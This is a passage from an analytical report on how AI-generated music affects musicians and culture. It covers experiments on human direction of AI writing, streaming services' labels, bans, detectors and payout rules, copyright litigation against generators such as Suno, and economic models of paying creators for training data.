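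A better test is whether people keep a change after learning where it came from. Speakers seem to have dropped "delve" once it became known as an AI word, which suggests they still controlled that part of their language. People who used the biased writing assistants kept the opinions they had picked up, even after the researchers told them about the bias. That is closer to lost influence, although the follow-up was immediate and people may need time to reconsider.

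People can also have good reason to keep a lasting change. In a problem-solving experiment that Youngblood and colleagues describe, AI players introduced a strategy that only one person in 600 found alone, and it survived through four later generations of human players. People can check for themselves whether a strategy gets better results and is worth keeping. They have no similar test for values, so the same persistence would be much harder to interpret.

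Researchers could test more directly whether AI models shape taste by borrowing the design of Salganik and colleagues' music experiment. They would randomly assign people to groups, give each group a catalogue from an AI model with different leanings, wait a year or more, and then offer everyone the full range. If each group preferred the kind of music it had been hearing, the models would have caused the difference, because the groups began with similar tastes.

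Even that would not prove that people had lost influence, since children raised in different human cultures also develop different tastes. The researchers would also need to know whether listeners who learned how their tastes had formed wanted to change them, and whether they could. People have lost influence if they want something different but can no longer find it or get anyone to make it, even if they enjoy what they have.

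### When people direct the AI

A second objection is that people still direct most AI works. Someone who uses AI to make a song about her divorce puts human experience into culture much as other songwriters do. Experiments suggest that even a little such direction can have a large effect, depending on when people give it.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, divided the writing of a story into planning, drafting and two rounds of review and revision. Stories that AI produced at every stage got higher ratings for creativity than fully human ones but were less varied. When a person did only the planning, the stories were as creative as the AI ones and more varied, and the added variety lasted through all the later AI stages. A person who only reviewed the story or wrote the draft made less difference. A person who did the revisions increased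 variety but lowered creativity. So someone who decides what a song is about may preserve much of the human contribution, even if AI does the rest.

In two experiments with 600 people, Jo and Raghavan paid some participants for originality and others for technical quality (*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, 2026). Most participants who had AI asked it for at least one complete draft, but they usually edited the result, and their final texts were noticeably more varied than the drafts. Rewarding originality made product pitches more varied still. It also made short stories more varied, but that difference could have been due to chance. On most measures, AI-assisted writing remained less varied than unaided writing. People with more AI experience relied more on its suggestions and wrote more similar texts, so the benefit of human editing could shrink as users become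 more comfortable with AI.

A novelist who wants to build a reputation has a much stronger reason to be original than someone uploading background music to collect royalties. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) finds that diversity falls as a larger share of a population uses AI, but that closer interaction between people and AI helps preserve it. The trend toward less interaction in commercial music tools is therefore a concern, since a generator that needs only one sentence is more convenient than one that requires many decisions.

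If software wrote the prompts and chose what to publish, this objection would no longer hold for the works themselves. Only the software's owners would still influence them, through the goals they set for the software.

### Influence without sales

Market share is also a poor measure of influence. Hip-hop began at parties in the Bronx in the 1970s, and for several years almost nobody could buy it on record, but it changed popular music around the world. A congregation may sing the same hymn for a century and generate little in royalties, and students read an assigned novel more closely than most people read many bestsellers. If AI took 90% of streams but schools, religions, critics and small scenes stayed in human hands, people could keep much more than 10% of their influence over values.

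Small scenes may also be unusually good at producing new ideas. Youngblood and colleagues cite experiments in which groups whose members had only partial contact with one another reached complex innovations that fully connected groups never found, because the members of connected groups all settled on the same solution too early. A small local scene can give its musicians similar separation. It needs a place to play and enough people who care about the music, but it doesn't need a large share of the market.

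By the same reasoning, a high human share of sales does not guarantee influence. AI is already entering some institutions that judge ideas rather than sell them. Abdulhai and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote or heavily edited 21% of the reviews for a leading machine learning conference in 2026. Those reviews gave scores about a point higher on average and put less weight on whether the research was clear and significant. Reviewers who rely on AI may have been more generous anyway, so the models may not have caused all the difference. Sales data would not show this kind of change, even though it affects which ideas a field takes seriously.

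This objection would still hold if the market filled with AI songs made without human direction, but not if teachers, critics and clergy also let AI choose the books, write the reviews and draft the sermons. They have other reasons to do this work themselves. For example, a congregation may care a great deal who is preaching. But they are also short of time, which gives them a reason to hand the work to AI.

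### What recorded music replaced

Musicians have been displaced on a large scale before. From the late 1920s, films with recorded sound put thousands of cinema musicians out of work, and records and jukeboxes later replaced many bands in bars and dance halls. The American musicians' union was so worried that it banned its members from making most commercial recordings between 1942 and 1944. But people still wrote and performed the music on the records, and recording led to new kinds of music. DJs at Bronx parties, for example, created a new style by playing other people's records.

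The history of recording is a good reason to doubt that any technology that takes work from musicians must also take away people's culture. It applies well to AI-assisted music, where the software may turn out to be another instrument. But records replaced only the people who would have played a song again. Someone still had to write the song and sing it the first time, so popular music could not drift far from what people wanted to express. Fully AI-generated songs can replace the writer and the first singer too. If software also selected those songs, no human would be their author, and the history of recording would offer little reassurance.

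The precedent is also less encouraging for most musicians, because recording moved influence from many local players to far fewer recording artists and the companies that promoted them. A dance band that lost its bookings to a jukebox in 1938 no longer had any say in what its town danced to, even though people had written and played every record in the machine.

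## Labels, exclusion, bans and payout rules on platforms

Streaming services can try to keep cheap AI songs from ending musicians' careers in several ways. They can label AI songs, leave them out of recommendations, stop paying for them or refuse to carry them. These measures all require the service to recognise AI music. Services can also change how they share royalties, which they can do without knowing whether AI made a song.

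### Labels and filters

Labels influence whether audiences accept AI-generated work. Deezer has labelled fully AI-generated music since June 2025 and tagged more than 14 million albums. Its planned switch will also remove AI tracks, albums and artists from search results. Deezer already leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations, so the switch will mainly affect people who search for something general, such as sleep music, and play whatever comes up.

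Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge in August 2026 and says it concerns an artist's public identity, not how the music was made. A real singer whose songs are all AI-generated therefore doesn't need one. Spotify's reviewers look for realistic AI-generated people, starting with artists who have fairly large audiences, so a profile with a picture of clouds and 300 AI-generated piano pieces would probably not get a badge. Artists can appeal against a badge.

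Spotify's listeners have to rely on credits that artists fill in voluntarily to find out how a song was made. Apple Music's tags also depend on what record labels and distributors declare, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TIDAL to automatically tag AI-generated music… and block it from earning royalties*. People who profit when listeners mistake AI songs for human ones have little reason to declare that the songs are AI-generated.

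Spotify also labels human artists. About 300,000 have a badge confirming that a real person is behind the profile, and Spotify says verified artists account for more than 99% of the artists its listeners actively search for. A musician can prove her identity much more easily than a service can prove that a song came from AI. But the badge is least useful to people who play playlists without looking at the artists' names.

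### Exclusion from recommendations

By August 2026 Deezer had excluded more than 42 million AI tracks. Spotify leaves out AI Personas unless a listener has shown interest, for instance by following one. In 2026 it also stopped recommending more than 50 million tracks that it considers "slop or spam".

Those 50 million are not all AI songs. *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges, Removes 75 Million “Spammy Tracks”* (Chelosky, 2026) quotes Spotify as saying that it combines listeners' reactions, upload patterns, track information and several outside AI detectors. This method is good at finding songs that people skip, but it is much less likely to exclude an AI song that people enjoy, which is the kind that could replace a human hit.

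Spotify has also removed 75 million tracks from its service for "serious or repeated violations of our rules", according to *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as 'AI-Generated Slop or Spam'* (Paul, 2026). Such tracks can include duplicates and artificially short recordings, whether people or AI made them. BetaNews' *Spotify removes 75 million spam tracks and introduces stronger AI rules* quotes the figure from a September 2025 statement about the previous twelve months, so it does not refer to a second removal in 2026.

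It is hard to tell how much exclusion has reduced listening to AI music. Genuine plays of AI songs make up less than 0.5% of listening both on Deezer, which excludes them from recommendations, and on Apple Music, which relies on declarations. This suggests that exclusion has made little difference so far, perhaps because most AI tracks would have found few listeners anyway. But the two services have different audiences and may count AI songs differently. Exclusion would matter more if AI songs became good enough to keep spreading after a recommender first promoted them.

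### Bans and lost royalties

TIDAL, a smaller streaming service, has progressively tightened its rules on AI music. In June 2026 it stopped paying royalties on music it identified as wholly AI-generated, and in July it began to label that music. In November it announced a ban. Houghton (2026), in *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks*, reports that from 9 December TIDAL will reject wholly AI-generated tracks and start deleting those it already has. People can still use AI to mix a song or separate its instruments. The ban covers AI recordings but not AI compositions, so TIDAL will accept a song written by a model if a person sings it.

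Hypebot's *TIDAL Figured Out AI Was the Problem* (2026) quotes Robert Andersen, who runs TIDAL, as saying that labelling AI tracks and withholding their royalties "wasn't enough to stem the tide". Wholly AI-generated tracks made up 43% of deliveries over 90 days and more than 60% on 6 November, four months after TIDAL stopped paying for them. Uploads probably continued because distributors can send a song to many services at once. If an uploader earns only 1% of their income from TIDAL, losing it gives them little reason to stop.

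TIDAL now forbids distributors to deliver wholly AI-generated tracks, but this ban will have the same limitation unless it changes what distributors do. If they start checking uploads, other services will benefit too. At present they seem to check very little. *An Empirical Analysis of AI Slop in Music Streaming* (Wu, Passananti et al., 2026) calls their AI policies "inconsistent and largely unenforced".

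TIDAL also reports that 96% of its 27 million AI-tagged tracks had no plays in three months. This is a share of tracks, though Houghton describes it as 96% of listeners ignoring AI music. The other 4% is about a million tracks, a few of which could have large audiences. A lack of plays also doesn't show that listeners rejected a track, since most of them will never have seen it. Many human songs probably go unheard too. Music Business Worldwide's *The AI Music Streaming Flood* (2026) cites Luminate figures implying that 55.3 million tracks of all kinds had no plays on any streaming service in 2025. Deleting unplayed tracks saves storage and clears up search results but returns no royalties to musicians.

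Bandcamp, where fans buy music directly from artists, introduced a broader ban in January 2026. Hot Press' *Bandcamp bans AI-generated music* (2026) reports that the ban covers music generated "wholly or in substantial part by AI" and that Bandcamp asks users to report suspicious tracks. The ban probably costs Bandcamp little, because people who pay an artist directly often care who the artist is.

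Chart compilers can also exclude AI songs. In January 2026, Sweden's official chart excluded a popular song by an artist called Jacub because it was mainly AI-generated. The song stayed on streaming services and kept its plays. Such a rule takes away publicity from the charts, which matters if songs become hits partly because people hear that others like them.

### How detectors work and how uploaders evade them

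Many generators first produce a compressed version of a song and then expand it into a full sound wave. The expansion can leave faint, regularly spaced peaks at certain frequencies, which people can't hear but software can find. Other detectors learn the differences from large collections of human and AI songs.

Simple changes to a recording can defeat a detector. Speeding a song up by 2%, for example, moves a peak at 5,000 hertz to 5,100, where the software may miss it. *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection* (2026) reports that speed changes drastically reduce the accuracy of current detectors. The paper's own detector accounts for these changes by estimating their size. It scored up to 0.986 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed AI songs and false alarms, but it only partly handled changes in pitch.

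*AI-Generated Music Detection in Broadcast Monitoring* (2026) notes that detectors can do very well in controlled tests but often do poorly on songs from generators that are new to them. They also did markedly worse on broadcast audio. Because detection can vary by generator, TIDAL's figures are harder to interpret. TIDAL attributes 94% of its AI-tagged tracks to the generator Suno, which may reflect Suno's popularity, but may also mean that the detector recognises Suno's songs best.

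Detectors are least reliable on songs that combine human and AI work. *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music* (2026) tested a system meant to detect whether AI had made a song's vocals or its accompaniment. The paper describes the system's performance as modest, with many false alarms, and does not cover other combinations, such as AI drums under a human guitar. TIDAL's rule against wholly AI-generated recordings is therefore much easier to enforce with software than Bandcamp's rule against music made "in substantial part" by AI.

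Uploaders can also get past a detector by uploading more songs. *IncrementDET* (2026) presents a detector that catches 90.8% of songs from twelve generators it has learned to recognise, at a setting meant to flag 1% of human songs by mistake. If its misses were random, about one AI song in 11 would get through, and an uploader could compensate by making 11 times as many. But a detector that recognises a generator may catch nearly all its songs, so this strategy could work much less well.

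### What false alarms cost

A musician whose song is wrongly flagged as AI can lose all her income from it, as well as her reputation, while a missed AI song costs each musician only a tiny amount. Deezer receives about 90,000 tracks a day that it does not classify as fully AI-generated. TIDAL has tagged 27 million tracks as AI, which is 6.3% of its catalogue, so it has about 400 million others. The table shows how many human songs a detector would wrongly flag if all these other tracks on both platforms were human.

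| False-alarm rate | Of 90,000 new tracks a day | Over a year | Of 400 million existing tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 328,500 | 4 million |
| 0.02% | 18 | 6,570 | 80,000 |
| 0.01% | 9 | 3,285 | 40,000 |

The lower false-positive rates are close to what the companies claim. Deezer puts its own rate below 0.01%, and Ircam Amplify, which supplies TIDAL's detector, claims less than 0.02%. Even at 0.02%, TIDAL could mistakenly delete tens of thousands of human recordings.

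An outside researcher would need a very large test to check such claims. *MUSEBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for AI music detectors, includes a separate set of 8,672 human tracks. A detector that wrongly flags one human track in 10,000 would probably flag at most one track in that set, and so would a detector with half that error rate. Test sets can also contain errors. *IncrementDET* found that collections of supposedly human music from open platforms can include AI uploads.

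Several of these papers recommend that a service look for other evidence before it acts on a detector's result. That is difficult at this scale because the service doesn't know which results are wrong and would have to check every flagged track. With 90,000 AI and 90,000 human tracks a day, the *IncrementDET* detector would flag about 82,600. At ten minutes each, checking them would take nearly 14,000 hours a day. A service can realistically check only the cases that someone appeals, so musicians have to discover the mistake and prove that they made their own songs.

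Services can tolerate more errors when they only want to measure how much AI music they carry. Suppose the same detector, which catches 90.8% of AI songs and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, flags 40% of uploads. The true AI share is then (0.40 − 0.01) / (0.908 − 0.01), or about 43%, and the service can calculate this without knowing which individual results are wrong. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) suggests that publishing such figures for different genres or royalty pools could influence listeners, advertisers and distributors without the service acting against any particular song.

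### Sharing each subscriber's fee separately

Under user-centric payout, an artist's payment is the sum, over all subscribers, of

subscriber's fee × plays of the artist by that subscriber ÷ all plays by that subscriber.

Suppose two subscribers pay $10 each and the service passes on all the money. One plays 10 human songs and the other plays 90 AI songs. Under pro-rata payout, the human songs have 10 of the 100 plays and earn $2 of the $20. Under user-centric payout, they earn the first subscriber's whole $10.

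The advantage depends on how much each person listens. If the first subscriber played 90 human songs and the second played 10 AI songs, user-centric payout would raise the AI songs' income from $2 to $10. User-centric payout therefore helps human musicians only if AI songs get most of their plays from heavy listeners. That is plausible for background music that people leave on all night, but much less so for an AI pop song that people choose to play.

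The effect on bots is clearer. Suppose 1,000 real subscribers each pay $10 a month and play 500 songs, and the service pays out 70% of its revenue. A fraudster opens one more account and has it play one of his AI songs about every 32 seconds, or 80,000 times a month. Under pro-rata payout, he collects about $966 for his $10 fee. Under user-centric payout, he collects at most $7, so he loses at least $3 a month on every account he pays for.

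Fraudsters could still take over other people's accounts. If a hacked subscriber normally plays ten songs a month, 90 fake plays would divert 90% of her fee, and so few plays might not look suspicious. In *Fraud-Proof Revenue Division on Subscription Platforms*, Ghosh, Neoh and colleagues (2025) looked for payout rules that remove the incentive to manipulate plays. They found that a rule widely used by streaming platforms fails to prevent fraud and makes detecting it computationally intractable. They propose another rule, ScaledUserProp, that meets all three of their conditions for resisting manipulation. In their experiments with real and artificial streaming data, it also appeared fairer than existing rules.

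User-centric payout has a drawback for artists with devoted fans. If a listener plays only one band, the band gets her whole fee whether she plays it ten times or a thousand. *Monotonicity in streaming problems* (2026) compares how payments respond when plays increase and finds that pro-rata payout does better by this standard.

Most musicians would notice little difference under user-centric payout. In 2021 France's national music centre estimated the effects of a switch using data from Deezer and Spotify. The ten most-streamed artists would have lost about 17% of their royalties, while artists outside the top 10,000 would have gained about 5% on average, usually no more than a few euros a year. The estimate predates the surge in AI music, but it suggests that user-centric payout would do more to discourage fraud than to make unprofitable music careers profitable.

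### Minimum plays and fraud penalties

Spotify pays royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams a year, which makes it harder to earn money by spreading plays thinly over a huge number of AI songs. At an assumed 0.4 cents a play, 200,000 tracks with 500 plays each in a year would otherwise earn $400,000, but under this rule they earn nothing.

The fraudster can respond by putting the same 100 million plays on 50,000 tracks, giving each 2,000. The threshold would not have stopped Michael Smith, whose songs averaged perhaps ten thousand plays each. It does make fraud slightly easier to detect, because the fake plays have to be concentrated on fewer songs.

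It also hurts human musicians whose plays are spread over many songs. A folk singer with 30 recordings and 900 plays on each has 27,000 plays but earns nothing, while a singer with one recording and 27,000 plays earns $108. Beginners and musicians in small genres are most likely to be in the folk singer's position. The sums are small, but they would be newcomers' first payments, which matters if a service wants to encourage newcomers.

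Apple Music fines those responsible for fraudulent plays. *AI Slop Now Floods Half of All Music Uploads* quotes the Apple executive Oliver Schusser as saying that the penalty has reduced fraud by 60% over time. But the figure is Apple's own, and some fraudsters may have learned to avoid detection or moved to other services. One advantage of a fine over a play threshold is that an honest musician with 900 plays loses nothing.

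### Paying more for work that AI seldom produces

A service could also pay people to make work that AI rarely produces, even if it can't tell which works are human. Chaimanowong (2026), in *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation*, models a platform where each creator makes one work. The creator can make it by hand, at a cost c, and get exactly the kind of work she wants. Or she can use AI, which costs nothing but produces a random work from the model's usual range. A work of a given kind earns its creator

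(1 − γ)(p/q)^α,

where γ is the platform's share of revenue, p is the proportion of consumers who want that kind of work, q is its proportion of everything on offer, and α sets how strongly earnings respond to scarcity. Because the model's range doesn't match what people want, AI floods some kinds of work and leaves others scarce. Chaimanowong proposes a fixed bonus for every work that earns more than a certain amount. Scarce works earn the most, so the bonus mainly rewards what AI seldom makes.

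For example, suppose half of consumers want love songs and half want sea shanties, but 90% of the songs AI produces are love songs. Let γ be 0.3, α be 0.5 and c be 1. If everyone uses AI, a love song earns 0.52 and a shanty earns 1.57. A creator would net 0.57 after costs by making a shanty by hand and 0.63 on average by using AI, so nobody makes shanties by hand. With a bonus of 0.1 for works that earn more than 1, making a shanty by hand nets 0.67 and using AI nets 0.64. Some creators then switch to making shanties by hand, until the extra supply lowers the price enough that both options net the same amount.

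Chaimanowong finds that a well-chosen bonus can increase valuable human work, improve the training data for later models and raise the platform's profit. In the sea-shanty example, however, the bonus costs the platform more than ten times what it brings in. In the paper's baseline without AI, a platform gains from paying a bonus only if its share of revenue γ is greater than α and creators would otherwise earn too little to cover their costs.

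The main obstacle to using this bonus on a music service is the model's assumption that each creator makes only one work. Someone who uploads 10,000 AI songs would produce about 1,000 shanties by chance and collect a bonus for each. The model also assumes that directing AI towards the kinds of work that pay best has a cost. If a one-line prompt can produce a good shanty, the bonus pays for AI shanties too.

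### Will platforms go on protecting human work?

These measures currently cost services very little because few people play the excluded songs. TIDAL and Bandcamp can also use their bans to attract customers who want human music, and Deezer's measures can help it sell its detector.

Spotify's interests are more mixed. In April 2026 its co-chief executive Gustav Söderström told investors that the rapid growth of AI music is "good for a company that aggregates content", because a larger catalogue makes recommendation more important. Spotify is also preparing a licensed tool for making AI remixes. If subscribers pay extra for it, Spotify will have a direct interest in getting people to listen to the remixes.

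There is a precedent for a streaming service promoting music that costs it less. According to Hypebot, the journalist Liz Pelly reported in Harper's Magazine in January 2025 that Spotify had partnerships with companies that produced cheap music and a team that worked to place it on playlists. Much of it was the kind of background music that AI can now make.

A streaming service could save a lot of money by recommending AI songs that it owns or licenses cheaply. Suppose it pays out 70% of the revenue from ordinary music but only 10% of the revenue from these songs. If they made up a tenth of all plays, the service would keep 36% of its revenue instead of 30%. It could do this while banning other people's AI songs as spam.

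Large record labels could resist this, since a streaming service without their catalogues would lose many subscribers. But a label that owns part of the AI music would have less reason to object, and independent musicians have very little leverage. Spotify's rule against recommending AI Personas is a default setting that it can change at any time. Services will find such rules harder to keep once listeners want AI songs enough to leave a service that hides them.

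## Copyright, payment for training data and public support

A platform can drop a voluntary rule on AI works as soon as the rule becomes too expensive. Courts and governments can impose binding rules, and governments can also pay artists directly. Such measures may protect creators' income, their audience or their influence over culture, but protecting one doesn't guarantee the others. An illustrator who receives €1,000 a month for letting a company train a model on her pictures would still have that income if all her customers switched to the model, but her new work would have no audience.

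### Who owns an AI song

US copyright protects only works with a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture that his AI system had made on its own, and the Copyright Office refused. An appeals court agreed with the Office, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The Court could still take up the question in a later case.

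The law is less clear on AI-assisted works. Thaler named the machine as the author, so the courts didn't have to decide how much a person must contribute, a question that Knobbe Martens' *Thaler v. Perlmutter* describes as unresolved. For the comic *Zarya of the Dawn*, the Copyright Office protected the human author's text and arrangement but not the AI images, according to Mills's *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (2026).

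The rule does little for musicians on streaming services, because the services generally pay for plays of AI songs whether or not anyone could enforce a copyright in them. It matters more to a film studio that wants to stop others from copying its theme tune, which gives the studio a reason to hire a composer. A café doesn't need to stop others from copying the music it plays, and may prefer music that nobody owns because it is cheaper. The rule therefore protects some commissioned work but could slightly speed up the displacement of musicians who make background music.

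### Does training need permission?

Copyright owners also argue that AI companies need permission to train on their works. In the United States, whether they do depends mainly on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without a licence. Courts deciding whether copying is fair consider, among other things, how it affects the market for the original. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two rulings from 2025. One court held that Anthropic's training was fair use for books it bought but not for books it downloaded from pirate sites. Another held that Meta's training on pirated books was fair use, but stressed that authors with better evidence might have won.

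Anthropic settled its case for $1.5 billion after the judge found that it had stored more than 7 million pirated books, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*. The payment was for piracy, and it doesn't entitle authors to anything when a company trains on books it has bought.

The Meta case lacked evidence for market dilution, the theory that large numbers of AI books could reduce sales of human-written ones without copying any of them. Law360's *IP Notebook* calls this theory unsettled. If courts accept it, competitive displacement would itself become a legal argument for requiring licences. Authors would probably have better evidence than musicians, because AI books reached about 20% of sales in one sample of recent genre fiction, while AI music receives less than 0.5% of Deezer's royalty pool by the earlier estimate.

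The main music case is the major labels' June 2024 suit against the song generator Suno. The court had not decided the fair-use question by 30 October 2026, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). Universal and Sony filed a second suit in September over another 60,202 recordings. PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit* (2026) reports that Suno admitted taking training audio from YouTube and pleaded fair use. The German collecting society GEMA won a case against Suno in a Munich court in summer 2026. Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*, reports that Suno disagrees with the ruling and may appeal.

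Even if the labels won their lawsuits outright, musicians might not regain their listeners, because Suno could buy a licence and carry on. If its users made five billion songs a year, an annual licence fee of $500 million would add only ten cents to the cost of each song. Refusing to license would do more to help musicians keep their listeners, but the labels have mostly used lawsuits to get better licensing terms.

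### What the labels have agreed to

Universal settled with Suno's rival Udio in October 2025, and Warner later withdrew its claim against Udio, according to ArtistDirect's *AI Music Platforms Suno and Udio Face Major Copyright Lawsuits* (2026). Warner has also made a deal with Suno, which leaves Universal and Sony as the only major labels without one. Suno says its newest models, v6, came from a partnership with the music industry. Universal and Sony allege that Suno found a roundabout way to train these models on unlicensed music too, according to Campbell's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (2026).

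Money from such deals goes to the labels first, and musicians may receive little of it. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, has sued Warner and Universal over their AI settlement money, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026). Session players are in a particularly weak position because they often have no claim on a recording's later earnings without a union agreement.

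Spotify's planned remix tool is a clear example of licensing that pays artists while AI changes what people hear. Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify plans Q1 2027 launch for AI covers and remixes tool* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the tool will let subscribers turn a folk song into a dance track, for instance, or hear a song as if another artist were singing it. Spotify is considering charging $4 to $5 a month on top of the normal subscription. Each artist will decide whether to take part, and royalties from a remix will go to the original song's artist. Universal, Merlin, Kobalt and Believe have signed licences, but today's biggest stars have been harder to persuade than some older acts.

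Spotify's co-chief executive Gustav Söderström has told investors that a fan's remix "increases the share of the streaming pool that you get". If so, it reduces everyone else's share. If remixes added 5% to all plays and their royalties came from the common pool, an artist whom nobody remixed would lose 4.8% unless the new fees increased the pool by 5%. With an ordinary subscription at $12 and the remix tool at $4.50, about one subscriber in eight would have to pay for the tool to produce that increase. The tool could therefore benefit a band with famous songs from the 1980s at the expense of a songwriter releasing her first single, who has nothing that fans want to remix.

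### Should distributors check what they deliver?

Most independent musicians need a distributor to get their songs onto streaming services. DistroKid, which says it delivers about 40% of the world's new music, charges a flat fee however many songs a customer uploads. Universal sued it in Delaware on 15 September 2026. *DistroKid moves to dismiss Universal Music's AI slop suit* (Boles, 2026) reports that Universal mainly accuses DistroKid of distributing altered copies of Universal's recordings and of flooding streaming services with AI "slop" while claiming to oppose it. The complaint lists 1,000 recordings, for which damages could reach $150 million.

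On 4 December DistroKid asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that Universal has pointed to only five instances of continued distribution among tens of millions of recordings, and that charging a flat fee gives DistroKid no reason to want more uploads. It also argues that fake plays benefit Universal more than any distributor, because Universal holds roughly 35% of the recorded-music market. Under pro-rata payout, that is true only if the fake plays are of Universal's own songs. When bots play other people's AI tracks, Universal loses about 35% of the diverted money. If AI tracks took 0.46% of a pool the size of Spotify's, Universal would lose about $18 million a year. That may explain why it is suing over something that costs a typical musician a few dollars.

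DistroKid is probably right about its own incentives, but its flat fee also makes a customer's ten-thousandth upload free. A charge of $1 per track would cost a songwriter with ten songs $10 and someone with 10,000 AI tracks $10,000. That would deter people who upload tracks hoping a few get played, but it would not stop a fraudster like Michael Smith, whose bots could earn about $40 from each song.

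Houghton (2026) reports in *UMG, Sony Sue DistroKid To Reveal Scale Of Suno, AI Music* that Universal and Sony asked a New York court to make DistroKid disclose how many AI tracks it detects each month and what royalties they earn. Despite the article's title, Sony has not sued DistroKid. The labels want to use the figures to show market harm in their case against Suno. The figures would also be very useful to researchers because they would cover many streaming services at once. Houghton adds that DistroKid's recent attempts to clean up its catalogue have sometimes removed music by legitimate human artists.

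### When payment increases displacement

Many artists' groups want AI companies to pay for training data. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) show in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* how creators could earn more from such payments but lose their customers. They model a platform, such as a stock-photo library, that sells works by two creators alongside works by an AI model trained on both creators' work.

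Customers' tastes are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with the weaker creator, L, at one end and the better one, H, at the other. A customer at point x gets a net benefit of

- q_L − P − x from L's work,
- q_H − P − (1 − x) from H's work,
- q_AI − P_AI from an AI work.

Here q is quality, P is the price of either creator's work and P_AI is the price of an AI work. The x and 1 − x terms measure how far each creator's style is from the customer's taste. AI works suit everyone perfectly, but their quality is the average of the two creators' quality plus the quality the model could achieve before training on their work.

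Each creator receives a fixed share of the revenue from her own sales. If her earnings don't cover her costs, she leaves, and the platform can't train on her work. Without compensation, the platform trains on the work of everyone who sells there and keeps all the AI revenue. With compensation, creators can refuse to let the platform train on their work, and those who agree split a share of the AI revenue equally. The table applies the formulas of Luo and colleagues to one of their examples, in which L's quality is 0.4, H's is 0.7 and creators' share of revenue is 30%.

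| | Before AI | AI, no payment for data | AI, payment for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers buying from L | 12.5% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Customers buying from H | 42.5% | 34.9% | 7.5% |
| Customers buying AI works | none | 60.2% | 92.5% |
| Price of creators' works | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Price of AI works | none | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| L's earnings | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.076 |
| H's earnings | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.090 |
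| Customers' total net benefit | 0.098 | 0.062 | 0.003 |

Without payment for training data, L stays only if her sales cover her costs, so the platform keeps the price of creators' works just low enough for that. With payment, her share of the AI revenue is enough to keep her, so the platform can charge more for creators' works than for AI works. L's customers then all switch to AI, although it is no better or cheaper than before. She earns about 15 times as much as she would without payment, all of it from her share of the AI revenue.

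Customers lose because creators' works become more expensive and the platform charges exactly what an AI work is worth to them. The combined gain of customers, creators and the platform still rises by about 5%, since more people get something that suits their taste. The platform's profit falls by about 9% in this example, so it would pay for data only if the law required it.

Better AI widens the gap between the systems with and without payment for training data. Without payment, the platform charges more for AI works but doesn't reduce the creators' sales, because it still needs both creators to stay. With payment, H also loses her remaining customers as AI improves, and eventually both creators earn all their income from their data.

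These results depend heavily on the assumption that neither creator is replaceable. Without L's data, the AI no longer suits customers at her end of the line, and the platform cannot profitably sell AI works alongside H's. A real library with hundreds of thousands of contributors would lose little if one photographer left, so it has little reason to protect her sales even when it pays nothing for data. The model therefore overstates the protection that creators would lose, and because it divides the AI revenue between only two people, it also overstates the income they would gain. It applies better to a major label or a large group of artists acting together.

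Luo and colleagues also assume that a creator who leaves can withdraw her data. They acknowledge that a platform with permanent rights to old works would have less reason to keep creators selling. This is a serious limitation, because a company can keep using a trained model after the creators leave.

Some extensions of the model weaken the effect. If directing the AI takes a lot of effort, customers find it less attractive, and L gets some of them back. In the example, that happens once the effort reduces the AI work's value to a customer by about 0.36, or two thirds. Paying creators according to how much they improve the AI makes less difference. L's share of the payment falls from half to 36%, but she still sells nothing. If her work hardly improved the AI, however, the payment might not cover her costs.

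The model leaves open whether creators who live off payments for their data would keep making new work. L's style would still affect what the AI produces, but she could no longer show an audience a new idea and see how people respond. Payment for old pictures would also give her no financial reason to make new ones. Payments tied to new work would be better for culture, though artists could use AI to make that work and still collect the payment.

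### One buyer and many sellers

In the model by Luo and colleagues, the law sets the creators' share of AI revenue. If creators have to negotiate a price instead, a dominant AI company can underpay them. Dai and colleagues consider one company that buys from many creators. They treat each work as an attempt at the best possible response, X, to a user's request:

s_i = X + ε_i + β_i η.

The creator's own error, ε_i, shrinks as she puts in more effort. The other error, η, is a trend or prejudice that creators share, and β_i measures how closely she follows it. An original creator has a β near 0. Effort h costs a creator ch²/2, where c is a constant, and the company pays her p per unit of effort, so she chooses h = p/c.

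The company has to raise the price of every unit to get more effort, so an extra unit costs it twice what it costs the creator. Each unit of an original creator's effort is equally valuable, so the company stops at half the amount that would be best for society. Extra effort from conventional creators quickly loses value because they repeat one another's errors, so even the ideal amount is small. In a large market of equally conventional creators, the company buys 1/∛2, or 79%, of the ideal amount. Dai and colleagues call the difference an "originality penalty".

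The penalty means that the market falls further short of what creators' work deserves when that work is original, not necessarily that original creators earn less than conventional ones. It is easier to apply to factual writing than to songs, since there is no best possible love song for musicians to approximate. Competition between AI companies would push up the price of training data. The model concludes that creators would make no effort at all if training were free, but only because nobody in it pays for the works themselves. In practice, musicians also write songs for audiences.

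Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that would bargain for all creators together and pay more for original contributions. In theory this restores the ideal amount of effort, but only if the intermediary knows how much each creator contributed. It would therefore need a way to measure originality, and if established artists ran it, they might choose a measure that favoured them. Collective bargaining would still give creators power they lack individually. A group of 100,000 photographers could withdraw enough pictures to matter, which a single photographer can't, and could demand a place in search results as well as money.

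### Labels required by law

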